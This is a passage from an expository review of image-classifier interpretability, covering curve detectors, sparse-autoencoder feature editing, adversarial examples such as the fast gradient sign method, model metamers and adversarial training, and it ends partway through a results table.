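Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They say that they understood the basics at first glance, and that a generated image and some photographs usually reveal a unit's main function. That may be true for curve detectors, but the prediction experiments with people give reason to doubt that it is true in general, and only a few families of units have been checked for the months needed to find out.

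Later layers are also harder to describe. One channel in mixed4a seemed to be a curve detector with two confusing extra orientations, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *Curve Detectors* cites it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, since one could call it a detector of curves, tilted circles or crockery.

Researchers also find features they didn't expect, such as a family of channels in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred patterns on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts these channels with curve detectors, which researchers had already found in the visual cortex of animals. High-low frequency detectors are probably useful for finding the boundary of an object against an out-of-focus background. They fit the idea of a concept that is unfamiliar to people but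 easy to describe once noticed.

It is less clear how far the findings extend beyond this network. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence for shared features anecdotal. This network and those three are all older convolutional networks. Olah mentioned that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features, so the results for photographs may not apply to every network that processes images.

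Automatic methods can find the important connections much faster. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, describes removing connections while trying to preserve the function of a category's output unit. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the circuit can substitute for that unit. The score peaked at 188% of the full network's value, with a median of 13.3% of the connections. A perfect copy would score 100%, so the score is hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. Even a circuit with 5% of the connections may be far too large for a person to understand.

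### Editing the final layer

Since single units often mix several features, recent work more often edits directions found by a sparse autoencoder. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, does this with permanent changes to the weights. He started with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, trained it further on ten easily distinguished classes, and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the 512 activations just before the final layer. For each class, he chose the feature with the largest average activation. He then changed every final-layer weight by the rule

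new weight = w · max(0, 1 ± α|c|),

where c is how strongly the feature uses the unit that the weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign enhances it. For example, with w = 2, c = 0.5 and α = 1, suppression reduces the weight to 1 and enhancement raises it to 3.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero, with little effect on the other nine classes. Suppressing it also changed the label of a picture containing both a church and a golf ball from "church" to "golf ball", as did enhancing the golf-ball feature. Flovik got similar control over a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the side effects were larger but still limited.

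This is good evidence of control but weaker evidence about hidden layers, because the last hidden layer was bound to contain something related to churches, and the method chose the feature for its association with that class. Two other editing methods also reduced accuracy on the chosen class to near zero. The edit also ignores the sign of c, so the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would produce the same change. It therefore tests which units matter to the class more than it tests the precise direction.

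Photographs of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps both activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, and enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network has other evidence for churches, such as steeples and stained glass. Suppressing the feature also slightly improved accuracy on chain saws, which would be hard to predict from pictures of towers.

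### Reconstructing an image with a feature raised or lowered

A change of label shows that a feature matters, but it doesn't show what the feature is. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, convert the edited activations back into an image, so that a viewer can compare a lowered version with a raised one. They used two large vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which represent an image as 256 patches. The procedure has four steps:

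1. Use a sparse autoencoder to express each patch's 1,024 activations as a combination of 16,384 possible features.
2. Find the patches that account for at least 80% of the chosen feature's activation in the image.
3. In those patches, replace the activations h with h + (γ − 1)zd, where z is the feature's strength and d its direction. Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and γ = 2 doubles it.
4. Run the remaining layer, then use a separately trained decoder to turn the result into an image.

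In one example, a feature seemed from the photographs to represent pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter, which supports the pale-feather interpretation.

To test such explanations, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each combination of model and dataset, with five pairs of photographs for each feature. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed greatly in how much they activated the feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then predicted which photograph had the higher activation. Its accuracy for DINOv3 features, in per cent, depended on what it had seen:

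| Explanation | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top photographs | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top photographs and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom photographs | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom photographs improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The bottom photographs, which barely activate the feature, helped considerably more than the reconstructions did and need no decoder. The judge was also a language model, so the scores don't show how much people would benefit.

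Like other learned priors, the decoder may add details that the feature doesn't contain. Gu and colleagues checked for this by feeding the reconstructed images back into the network. The chosen feature moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A reconstruction may therefore show a clear change other than the one the researcher intended.

They had more success with features of the summary token, a separate list of activations that combines information from the whole image. The decoder can't use that token, so they worked backwards from each summary feature to the patch features that most affected it and changed those together. The summary feature then moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time, and its rank correlation with the strength of the edit was 0.93, compared with 0.71 for single patch features. The patch features behind one summary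 feature responded to different things, including colour, shape and whether an object was present.

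## Testing for failures with adversarial examples and matched activations

Researchers can search for images where a description of a hidden unit fails, using the same kind of gradient that generates pictures of units.

A network can differ from human vision by reacting strongly to a change that people can't see, or by ignoring a change so drastic that people no longer recognise the image. Adversarial examples test for the first failure, and metamers, which are different images with nearly identical activations, test for the second.

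Even a simple unit can have both failures. Suppose a unit computes 100(a − b), where a and b are the brightnesses, from 0 to 1, of a pixel and its neighbour to the right. Raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 with b at 0.50 moves the activation from 0 to 1. Nobody would see the difference, but it could switch on a later unit with a threshold of 0.5. A nearly black pair, (0.1, 0.1), and a nearly white pair, (0.9, 0.9), both give 0. Yet the unit has a clear meaning, since it measures how much brighter the left pixel is than the right one. So neither failure is enough to show that a representation is noise.

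### The smallest change that produces a wrong label

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem. Given a photograph x and a chosen wrong label l, find the change r that minimises

|r| subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1,

where f is the network's label. The second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range of brightness.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its correct label, but if c is too small, the image changes more than it needs to. They searched for a value in between.

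They measured distortion as the typical change per pixel,

√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n),

where x′ is the altered image and n is the number of pixel values. For AlexNet, the average over 64 photographs was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The altered photographs they published were a random selection, and AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich".

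Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network they studied. One of these networks had learned its hidden layers from about 10 million YouTube images without labels. They trained a classifier on its last layer to recognise cars, and slight changes to photographs of cars made it fail. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on training the hidden layers with labels.

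### Blind spots that random noise misses

In experiments on handwritten digits, these changes caused far more errors than stronger random noise. Two small classifiers, each with two hidden layers, made no mistakes on their training images. Changes with an average distortion of 0.058 for one classifier and 0.065 for the other reduced their accuracy on those images to 0%. Gaussian noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors in either classifier. Noise with a distortion of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

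The direction of the change matters, and a random change almost never points in a harmful direction. Szegedy and colleagues used the term "blind spots" for the regions where classifiers fail, and compared them to the rational numbers. Every point on a line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a point chosen at random will almost certainly not be rational. Similarly, nearly every photograph may have an adversarial example very close to it, although ordinary test images almost never include one. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not deeply understand how often such images occur.

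Some of the altered digits also misled other networks. Of the examples made for the larger of the two classifiers, 20.3% also caused errors in the smaller one, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. Szegedy and colleagues then divided the 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained a network on each half, and altered the test digits to mislead the first network. The second network, which had seen none of the first one's training images, made these errors:

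| Change to the test digits | Distortion | Errors by the second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.4% |
| Made for the first network | 0.062 | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.7% |
| Made for the first network, then enlarged | 0.1 | 43% |

The smallest successful change is barely large enough to cause an error in the first network, so it's not surprising that it rarely causes one in the second. When enlarged, the same change caused about 16 times as many errors as random noise of equal size.

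These shared errors, like the fooling images that different networks labelled the same way, are some evidence against the noise hypothesis. They suggest that both networks learned similar patterns from the digits, including some that people don't use. But the effect was uneven. Changes made for the second network, even when enlarged, caused errors in the first only 27% of the time.

### How many small changes add up

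Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to make adversarial examples, based on simple arithmetic.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. Now change every pixel by 1/255, a single step of brightness. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every pixel raises the score, and the total increase is

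150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned change has 388 times the effect of the random one, although both change each pixel by the same amount. Random changes would have to shift each pixel by 388 steps of brightness to match it, but the scale has only 255. In a classifier with two labels, adding 5.9 to the difference between the logits can raise the probability of the wrong label from 5% to 95%.

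More generally, if the n weights have an average size of m and no pixel may change by more than ε, the score can rise by as much as εmn. An attacker can therefore raise the score further in an image with more pixels, even if the limit on each pixel stays the same.

A real network isn't a single weighted sum, but the fast gradient sign method treats the gradient of its loss as if it were a list of weights:

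1. Run the photograph through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards to find the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the signs of the gradient and discard the sizes.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the photograph.

The change is ε · sign(∂J/∂x), where J is the loss. Computing it takes one backward pass, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' search takes many.

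Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007, equal to the smallest step in an ordinary image file after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. On handwritten digits they used ε = 0.25, a change that is easy to see. They considered this fair because each pixel in those images is close to pure black or pure white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. A network with maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

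The clearest case for the noise hypothesis comes from a model with no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a single weighted sum of pixels to distinguish 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. Adversarial changes to the pixels with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. For a model this simple, the signs of the weights determine the most harmful change. The researchers printed these signs as a picture, and people could not readily see that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

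A harmful pattern can therefore look like static even when the classifier it misleads is completely transparent. This model had no hidden representation that could have been meaningless, and its weights distinguished the two digits correctly 98.4% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with this weakness to a "Potemkin village" that works only on naturally occurring images. That is a reasonable objection to saying that a network has learned the human concept of a 3, but it does not imply that the network's weights are unrelated to 3s.

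Researchers still dispute how far the arithmetic of weighted sums explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less like a weighted sum in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in a random direction, which this explanation does not predict.

### Giving one photograph the activations of another

If a tiny change to the pixels alters the label, some layer must have made that change much larger. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much, at most, each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could stretch the difference between two inputs. The limits were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the rest. Their product, about 790,000, is a limit for the whole network. No real change is likely to come near it, because every layer would have to stretch the change as much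 as possible. The limit is too high to rule out adversarial examples, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

Sabour and colleagues (2015) showed that one can also control where the hidden activations end up. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their method. Instead of choosing a wrong label, they chose a second photograph t from a different class and looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

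|h(x′) − h(t)|² subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| < ε for every pixel value i,

where h is the list of activations in one hidden layer. The altered image looks like the first photograph, x, while its activations in that layer resemble those of the second.

The same arithmetic explains how this is possible. Suppose that a unit is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and that its output is 2 for the first photograph and 8 for the second. Changing every pixel value in one photograph by 0.006 in the right direction makes the outputs equal, because 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.006 = 6. In a real layer, many units have to match at once, but there are also a great many pixels to adjust.

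Sabour and colleagues then used a separate method to turn the altered image's activations back into a picture, and the result resembled the second photograph. The visualisation had worked, because it showed what was in the hidden layer, but this differed from what a person sees in the altered image.

This result is only weak evidence against the noise hypothesis. Reconstructing a recognisable picture from a layer's activations shows that the layer has preserved information about an image, but a layer with random weights could also preserve much of it. The result is stronger evidence of a practical problem, which is that even an accurate picture of a network's activations may not match the scene in front of the camera.

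### Units that respond to objects that aren't there

Sabour and colleagues designed their method to alter an image so that its activations match those of another photograph. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) tested how individual units respond to attacks designed only to change the label.

Dong and colleagues made ten altered versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, one for each of the ten labels to which the networks gave the lowest probability. Each alteration had to mislead AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at the same time. For each unit, they then compared the 1% of unaltered photographs that activated it most with the 1% of altered photographs that activated it most.

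Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 looked like a bird-head detector when tested on ordinary photographs. In the altered photographs, it responded to all sorts of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. It did not respond to altered photographs that contained real birds. Other units that seemed to detect objects behaved in the same way.

To measure this across many units, Dong and colleagues compared three sets of labels for each unit: the labels of its top ordinary photographs, the original labels of its top altered photographs, and the wrong labels at which the attack had aimed. They gave partial credit for related labels, using the formula

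exp(−d²/2),

where d is the number of steps between two labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree. Two kinds of cat that are two steps apart count as 0.14 of a match, and a cat and a dog that are four steps apart count as only 0.0003. If a unit's top photographs all show one kind of bird, and its top altered images are lorries that the network labels as that bird, the similarity is 0 for the original contents and 1 for the wrong labels.

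They also scored each unit by how closely related the labels of its top photographs were. Five volunteers judged which unit in each of 2,000 pairs represented a higher-level concept, and the score agreed with them 84% to 89% of the time. The higher a unit's score, the less its response to altered images matched their real contents and the more it matched the wrong label.

The last convolutional layer as a whole moved in the same direction. The first column below gives the average distance from an altered image's activations to those of photographs with its original label, where 1 is the usual distance between two such photographs. The second gives the average distance to photographs with the wrong label, where 1 is the usual distance between a photograph with the original label and one with the wrong label.

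| Network | Distance to the original label | Distance to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

Dong and colleagues concluded that the units respond to patches that help distinguish the labels, rather than truly detecting objects. They are right that "bird-head detector" is an unreliable description, because the unit can be active when the image contains no bird and inactive when it does.

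But their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unit 147 is noise. The unit was active on altered images that the network labelled as birds, so it appears to have kept its role as evidence for "bird" even though it no longer reflected what was in the photograph. This was partly inevitable, because an attack that produces the label "bird" must change some of the activations that normally lead to it.

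The altered images' activations were not entirely normal either. Dong and colleagues modelled the usual activations for each label as a bell curve and checked whether an image was an outlier for the label it received. Given one altered and one ordinary image, this method would identify the altered one 93% of the time for ResNet-18 and 82% for AlexNet. However, the attack was not designed to avoid this check, and an attacker who knew about it could add it to the optimisation.

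### Different images with the same activations

The word "metamer" comes from the study of human perception. Two physically different mixtures of light are metamers if they look the same colour because they produce the same response in the eye. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks by generating images and sounds that produce the same activations as a natural example, to find out which differences a network ignores.

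A classifier must ignore some differences between images to give two photographs of dogs the same label. A linear layer that turned 150,528 pixel values directly into 4,096 activations would ignore changes to the image in at least 146,432 independent directions. Rectifiers discard more information, since they turn both −1 and −50 into 0. If two images have identical activations at one layer, they also have identical activations at every later layer, so the set of images that match a given image can only stay the same or grow from one layer to the next.

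Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, carried out a larger study. Their procedure was:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record all the activations A at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and compute its activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Change the pixels to reduce |A − A′|/|A|, and repeat for 24,000 steps.
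4. Keep the image only if its activations match those of the photograph far better than chance and the network gives both the same label.

For example, if A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.5), the mismatch is 0.5/5 = 0.1. To decide what counted as better than chance, they compared the activations of a million random pairs of training examples.

The procedure resembles activation maximisation, but a metamer produces almost exactly the activations of an ordinary photograph, so one can't dismiss it as an exaggerated stimulus. Feather and colleagues left out the usual regularisers because favouring natural-looking images would have hidden the differences they wanted to find.

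People then saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear", "chair" or "truck". Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people correctly classified 88.8% of natural photographs, and online participants did at least as well.

Metamers from the early stages usually looked like the original photograph. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages and were close to chance at the last ones, while the networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. This happened with all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result, with late metamers that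 sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The activations matched closely, and small differences in match quality did not predict which images people could recognise. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained on images with altered textures so that the networks would rely more on shape. The preference for texture behind the leopard-print sofa example therefore doesn't explain it. Adding a smoothness penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural photographs.

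### Quirks of a single network

An image of static that the network treats as a bear shows that activations which normally accompany a bear can also have another cause. The optimiser had to search for thousands of steps to find such an image. It does not show that the activations are noise, because photographs of bears still produce similar activations to one another. Similarly, the two-pixel unit still measures contrast even though it gives 0 both for pairs of black pixels and for pairs of white pixels.

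A more worrying result was that other networks generally couldn't recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 either. Across 219 stages of different networks, the metamers that other networks recognised best were also the ones people recognised best. If the task required a network to ignore a certain difference, other networks trained on the task should ignore it too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network.

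This result supports a limited version of the doubt about hidden layers, that a representation can track the contents of photographs and still have large arbitrary parts that show up only on other kinds of images. It also contrasts with the attacks on digits, some of which worked on more than one network. Networks may have more in common in what they react to than in what they ignore, although the two experiments used very different networks and images.

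Individual people might also have quirks that go unnoticed, because nobody can currently generate metamers for one person's brain. Doing so would require access to its detailed responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to a network's design or training greatly reduced its quirks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many. They also suggest that the brain may discard less information than the networks do. For example, it could represent an object's identity and pose along separate directions, and read off the identity without losing the pose.

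### Fixing one failure without fixing the other

A network can resist adversarial examples without passing the metamer test, and vice versa. It resists adversarial examples if it gives the same label to images that look the same to a person, and it passes the metamer test if images that produce the same activations look like the same kind of object to a person.

Feather and colleagues demonstrated this with two modified versions of AlexNet. One blurred its channels before shrinking them, which reduces aliasing, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. Both were more resistant to adversarial examples than the original, and by about the same amount. But people recognised the first version's metamers much more easily, especially those from the intermediate stages.

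Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels made metamers easier to recognise in every image network tested, whereas training on random changes of the same size did not. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, how well a network resisted attack was not significantly related to how easily people recognised its metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). A high robustness score is therefore not enough to show that a network ignores the same things as people.

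### What a robustness score measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack. The number means little without the size of the permitted change and the attack method, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed.

Dong and colleagues' results show how much the size matters. They retrained their three networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, then attacked the old and new versions with the fast gradient sign method. Here ε is the number of brightness steps by which each pixel value could change, and the figures are percentages of ImageNet photographs labelled correctly:

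| Network | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.5 | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| AlexNet, retrained | 49.9 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| VGG-16 | 68.2 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| VGG-16, retrained | 62.8 | 47.7 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18, retrained | 64.2 | 20.7 | 3.6 |

The retrained VGG-16 looks fairly robust at one step of brightness and very fragile at five. All three retrained networks also lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the original collection of 500,000 altered images, they scored between 41% and 46%, while the old networks had scored below 1%. That was an easier test, because the images had been altered to fool the old networks rather than the retrained ones.

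These figures date from 2017, so they don't show how well the best image classifiers of 2025 and 2026 resist attack. They also come from a single-step attack. An attack that takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one, would probably lower them further.

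## Explaining why meaningful features can still be fooled

A network can have units that respond to dogs in ordinary photographs and still be fooled by a change too small to see. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for both facts. One explanation attributes the weakness to the photographs, which contain fragile patterns that do predict the label. Another attributes it to the hidden layers, where features overlap and many small changes can add up. Some other failures need neither explanation, because the network is responding to something anyone can see.

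### Fragile patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that help to predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any such pattern, including ones that people can't see.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose there are two labels, y = 1 and y = −1.

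- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum runs over every change δ that an attacker may make. It still predicts the label after the worst permitted change.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this second test.

A two-pixel example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. In this example, each pixel's value follows a bell curve, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2.

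| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average when y = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average when y = −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.71 |

Either pixel alone gives the right label 84% of the time. But the attacker's change is small compared with the differences in the first pixel and large compared with those in the second, so only the second is non-robust.

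The most accurate classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance, which gives x₁ + 10x₂. Its average score for images with y = 1 is 2. The attacker can lower this by 0.2 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.2, which makes the average negative. Relying on the second pixel is still justified, because it is the best way to label ordinary images.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers more than it was meant to. Adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though no fragile pattern in the photographs predicts anything. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they credit to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). They reply that their experiments rule out such features, because a network that learned from them would not have worked on new photographs.

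### Training on labels that look wrong

Their main experiment tests whether fragile patterns are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs have ten labels.
2. Pick a target label for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every label to the next one in the list. Under the fixed rule, every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network gives it the target label. The length of the change, |δ|, may not exceed 0.5, which is typically about two of the 255 steps of brightness for each pixel value.
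4. Replace the correct label with the target label.
5. Train a new network on these photographs only, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the fixed rule produces a collection in which every label is wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's labels into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". The new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs was:

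| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule's result of 43.7% is the most striking, because a network that had learned from visible features would have done worse than guessing. It would have learned to label anything that looks like a cat "deer", including the cats in the test photographs. The network must have learned something else that links the altered cats to real deer.

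This also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another. If both networks learned the same fragile patterns from the photographs, a change that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule photographs and found that the designs that learned most from them were fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

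### Leaks, copies and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several responses, three of which bear directly on this experiment.

One concern was that visible features might have leaked into the altered photographs. When the labels are random, furriness at first has no relation to the label "dog". But an attack that pushes photographs towards "dog" may make each of them slightly furrier, and a new network could learn from that. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten provably robust features from a simple classifier. Training on these features alone gave 23.5% accuracy for random labels but only 6.81% for the fixed rule. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result, and perhaps more than this simple test could detect, but Goh found no sign of it under the fixed rule. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly to exclude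 such leakage.

Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the alterations aren't needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 briefly, so that it still made many mistakes, and collected the 18,768 training photographs it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs, with the wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels then classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

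Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly copies the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this copying is what they had claimed. If the old network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often have green backgrounds, the new one can learn from that mistake that green suggests a frog. The reply is persuasive on this point, but Wallace's results still weaken the original argument because they show that learning from wrong labels is not special to adversarial examples.

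The best answer to Wallace came from another critic. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that fool one network but no others, by minimising

L(f, x′, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, correct label),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten others trained on the same photographs. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with an ordinary attack and with his own. The second column below shows how often the attack also gave the target label in a newly trained network. The last two show how often a network trained on the altered photographs gave an ordinary test photograph its correct label, or the next label in the list.

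| Attack | Works on a new network | Correct label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to match the visible features with the wrong labels, as one would expect if the alterations contained nothing useful. The examples fooled the original network 99.3% of the time, so its labels were consistent, but training new networks on those labels was not enough to reproduce what it had learned.

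Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, and he built a task in which the images contain no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white apart from a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was fooled on almost every test image by a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

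Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs would not remove the fragile patterns. Together, the experiments suggest that adversarial examples have at least two sources, and that those that fool many networks are more likely to come from patterns in the photographs.

This account counts against the noise hypothesis, because it implies that even changes that look like static can be regularly related to the contents of photographs. It is consistent with the milder doubt that some content is regular and useful but unlike human concepts. It also raises a problem for visualisation. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, as long as a network relies on fragile patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

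### Training against an attacker

If fragile patterns make ordinary networks hard to read, a network that can't use them should be easier to read. Adversarial training provides a way to test this. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise E[L(x, y)], the average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ].

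The inner maximum is over the attacker's changes to the photographs, while the outer minimum is over the network's weights. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice each training step first runs a short attack that alters the photographs to raise the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, which keep their correct labels.

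The two-pixel example shows what this does to the weights. For two labels with bell-curve inputs, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training still learns the correct averages but acts as if the pixels varied more than they do. It replaces a variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the permitted change grows. With λ = 1, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 2.62 and 1.11. Dividing the averages by these gives weights of 0.38 and 0.09, compared with 1 and 10 before. The robust classifier relies mainly on the first pixel.

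The weights are also the gradient that activation maximisation follows. The direction from the midpoint to the average image with y = 1 is (1, 0.1). The ordinary gradient, (1, 10), is about 79 degrees away from this direction, and the robust gradient is about 8 degrees away. The ordinary gradient shows mostly the second pixel, where the two classes barely differ, while the robust gradient looks like the difference between them.

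### Pictures from robust networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked for the same effect in deep networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet against attacks of length up to 3, or about two steps of brightness for a typical pixel value. They then used gradient ascent to maximise the activations of chosen units in its last hidden layer, without a smoothness penalty, random movement or learned prior.

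As expected, the images generated for an ordinary ResNet-50 strongly excited their units but looked meaningless, and many still resembled the image the procedure started from. The robust network produced recognisable patterns, including stripes and red limbs, and each unit produced the same pattern from different starting photographs and from noise. The test photographs that most excited a unit showed the same thing as its generated image. Engstrom and colleagues included units chosen at random, though they judged the pictures by eye.

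They also tried to work back from a list of activations to an image. They altered a photograph x₁ until its activations in the last hidden layer were as close as possible to those of a different photograph, x₂. Sabour and colleagues had done the same in 2015, but with a tight limit on how much the photograph could change. With an ordinary network, the image again looked like x₁, but with the robust network it came to look like x₂, even when they started from noise or used a photograph of something the network had never been trained to recognise. The match was not exact, so they call the robust representation approximately invertible.

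A robust network might only seem better because small changes have no effect on it. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by limiting how far x₁ could be changed. The ordinary network's activations reached the target after a small change. The robust network's activations stayed well short of it until the change was far larger than any used in training, so the effect of training extended well beyond the attacks it included. Even so, Feather and colleagues found that late-layer metamers of robust networks were harder for people to recognise than photographs.

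Robustness also costs accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50, where the attack could change an image by a length of up to 3:

| Training | Restricted ImageNet | Under attack | Full ImageNet | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.01% | 4.74% | 76.13% | 0.13% |
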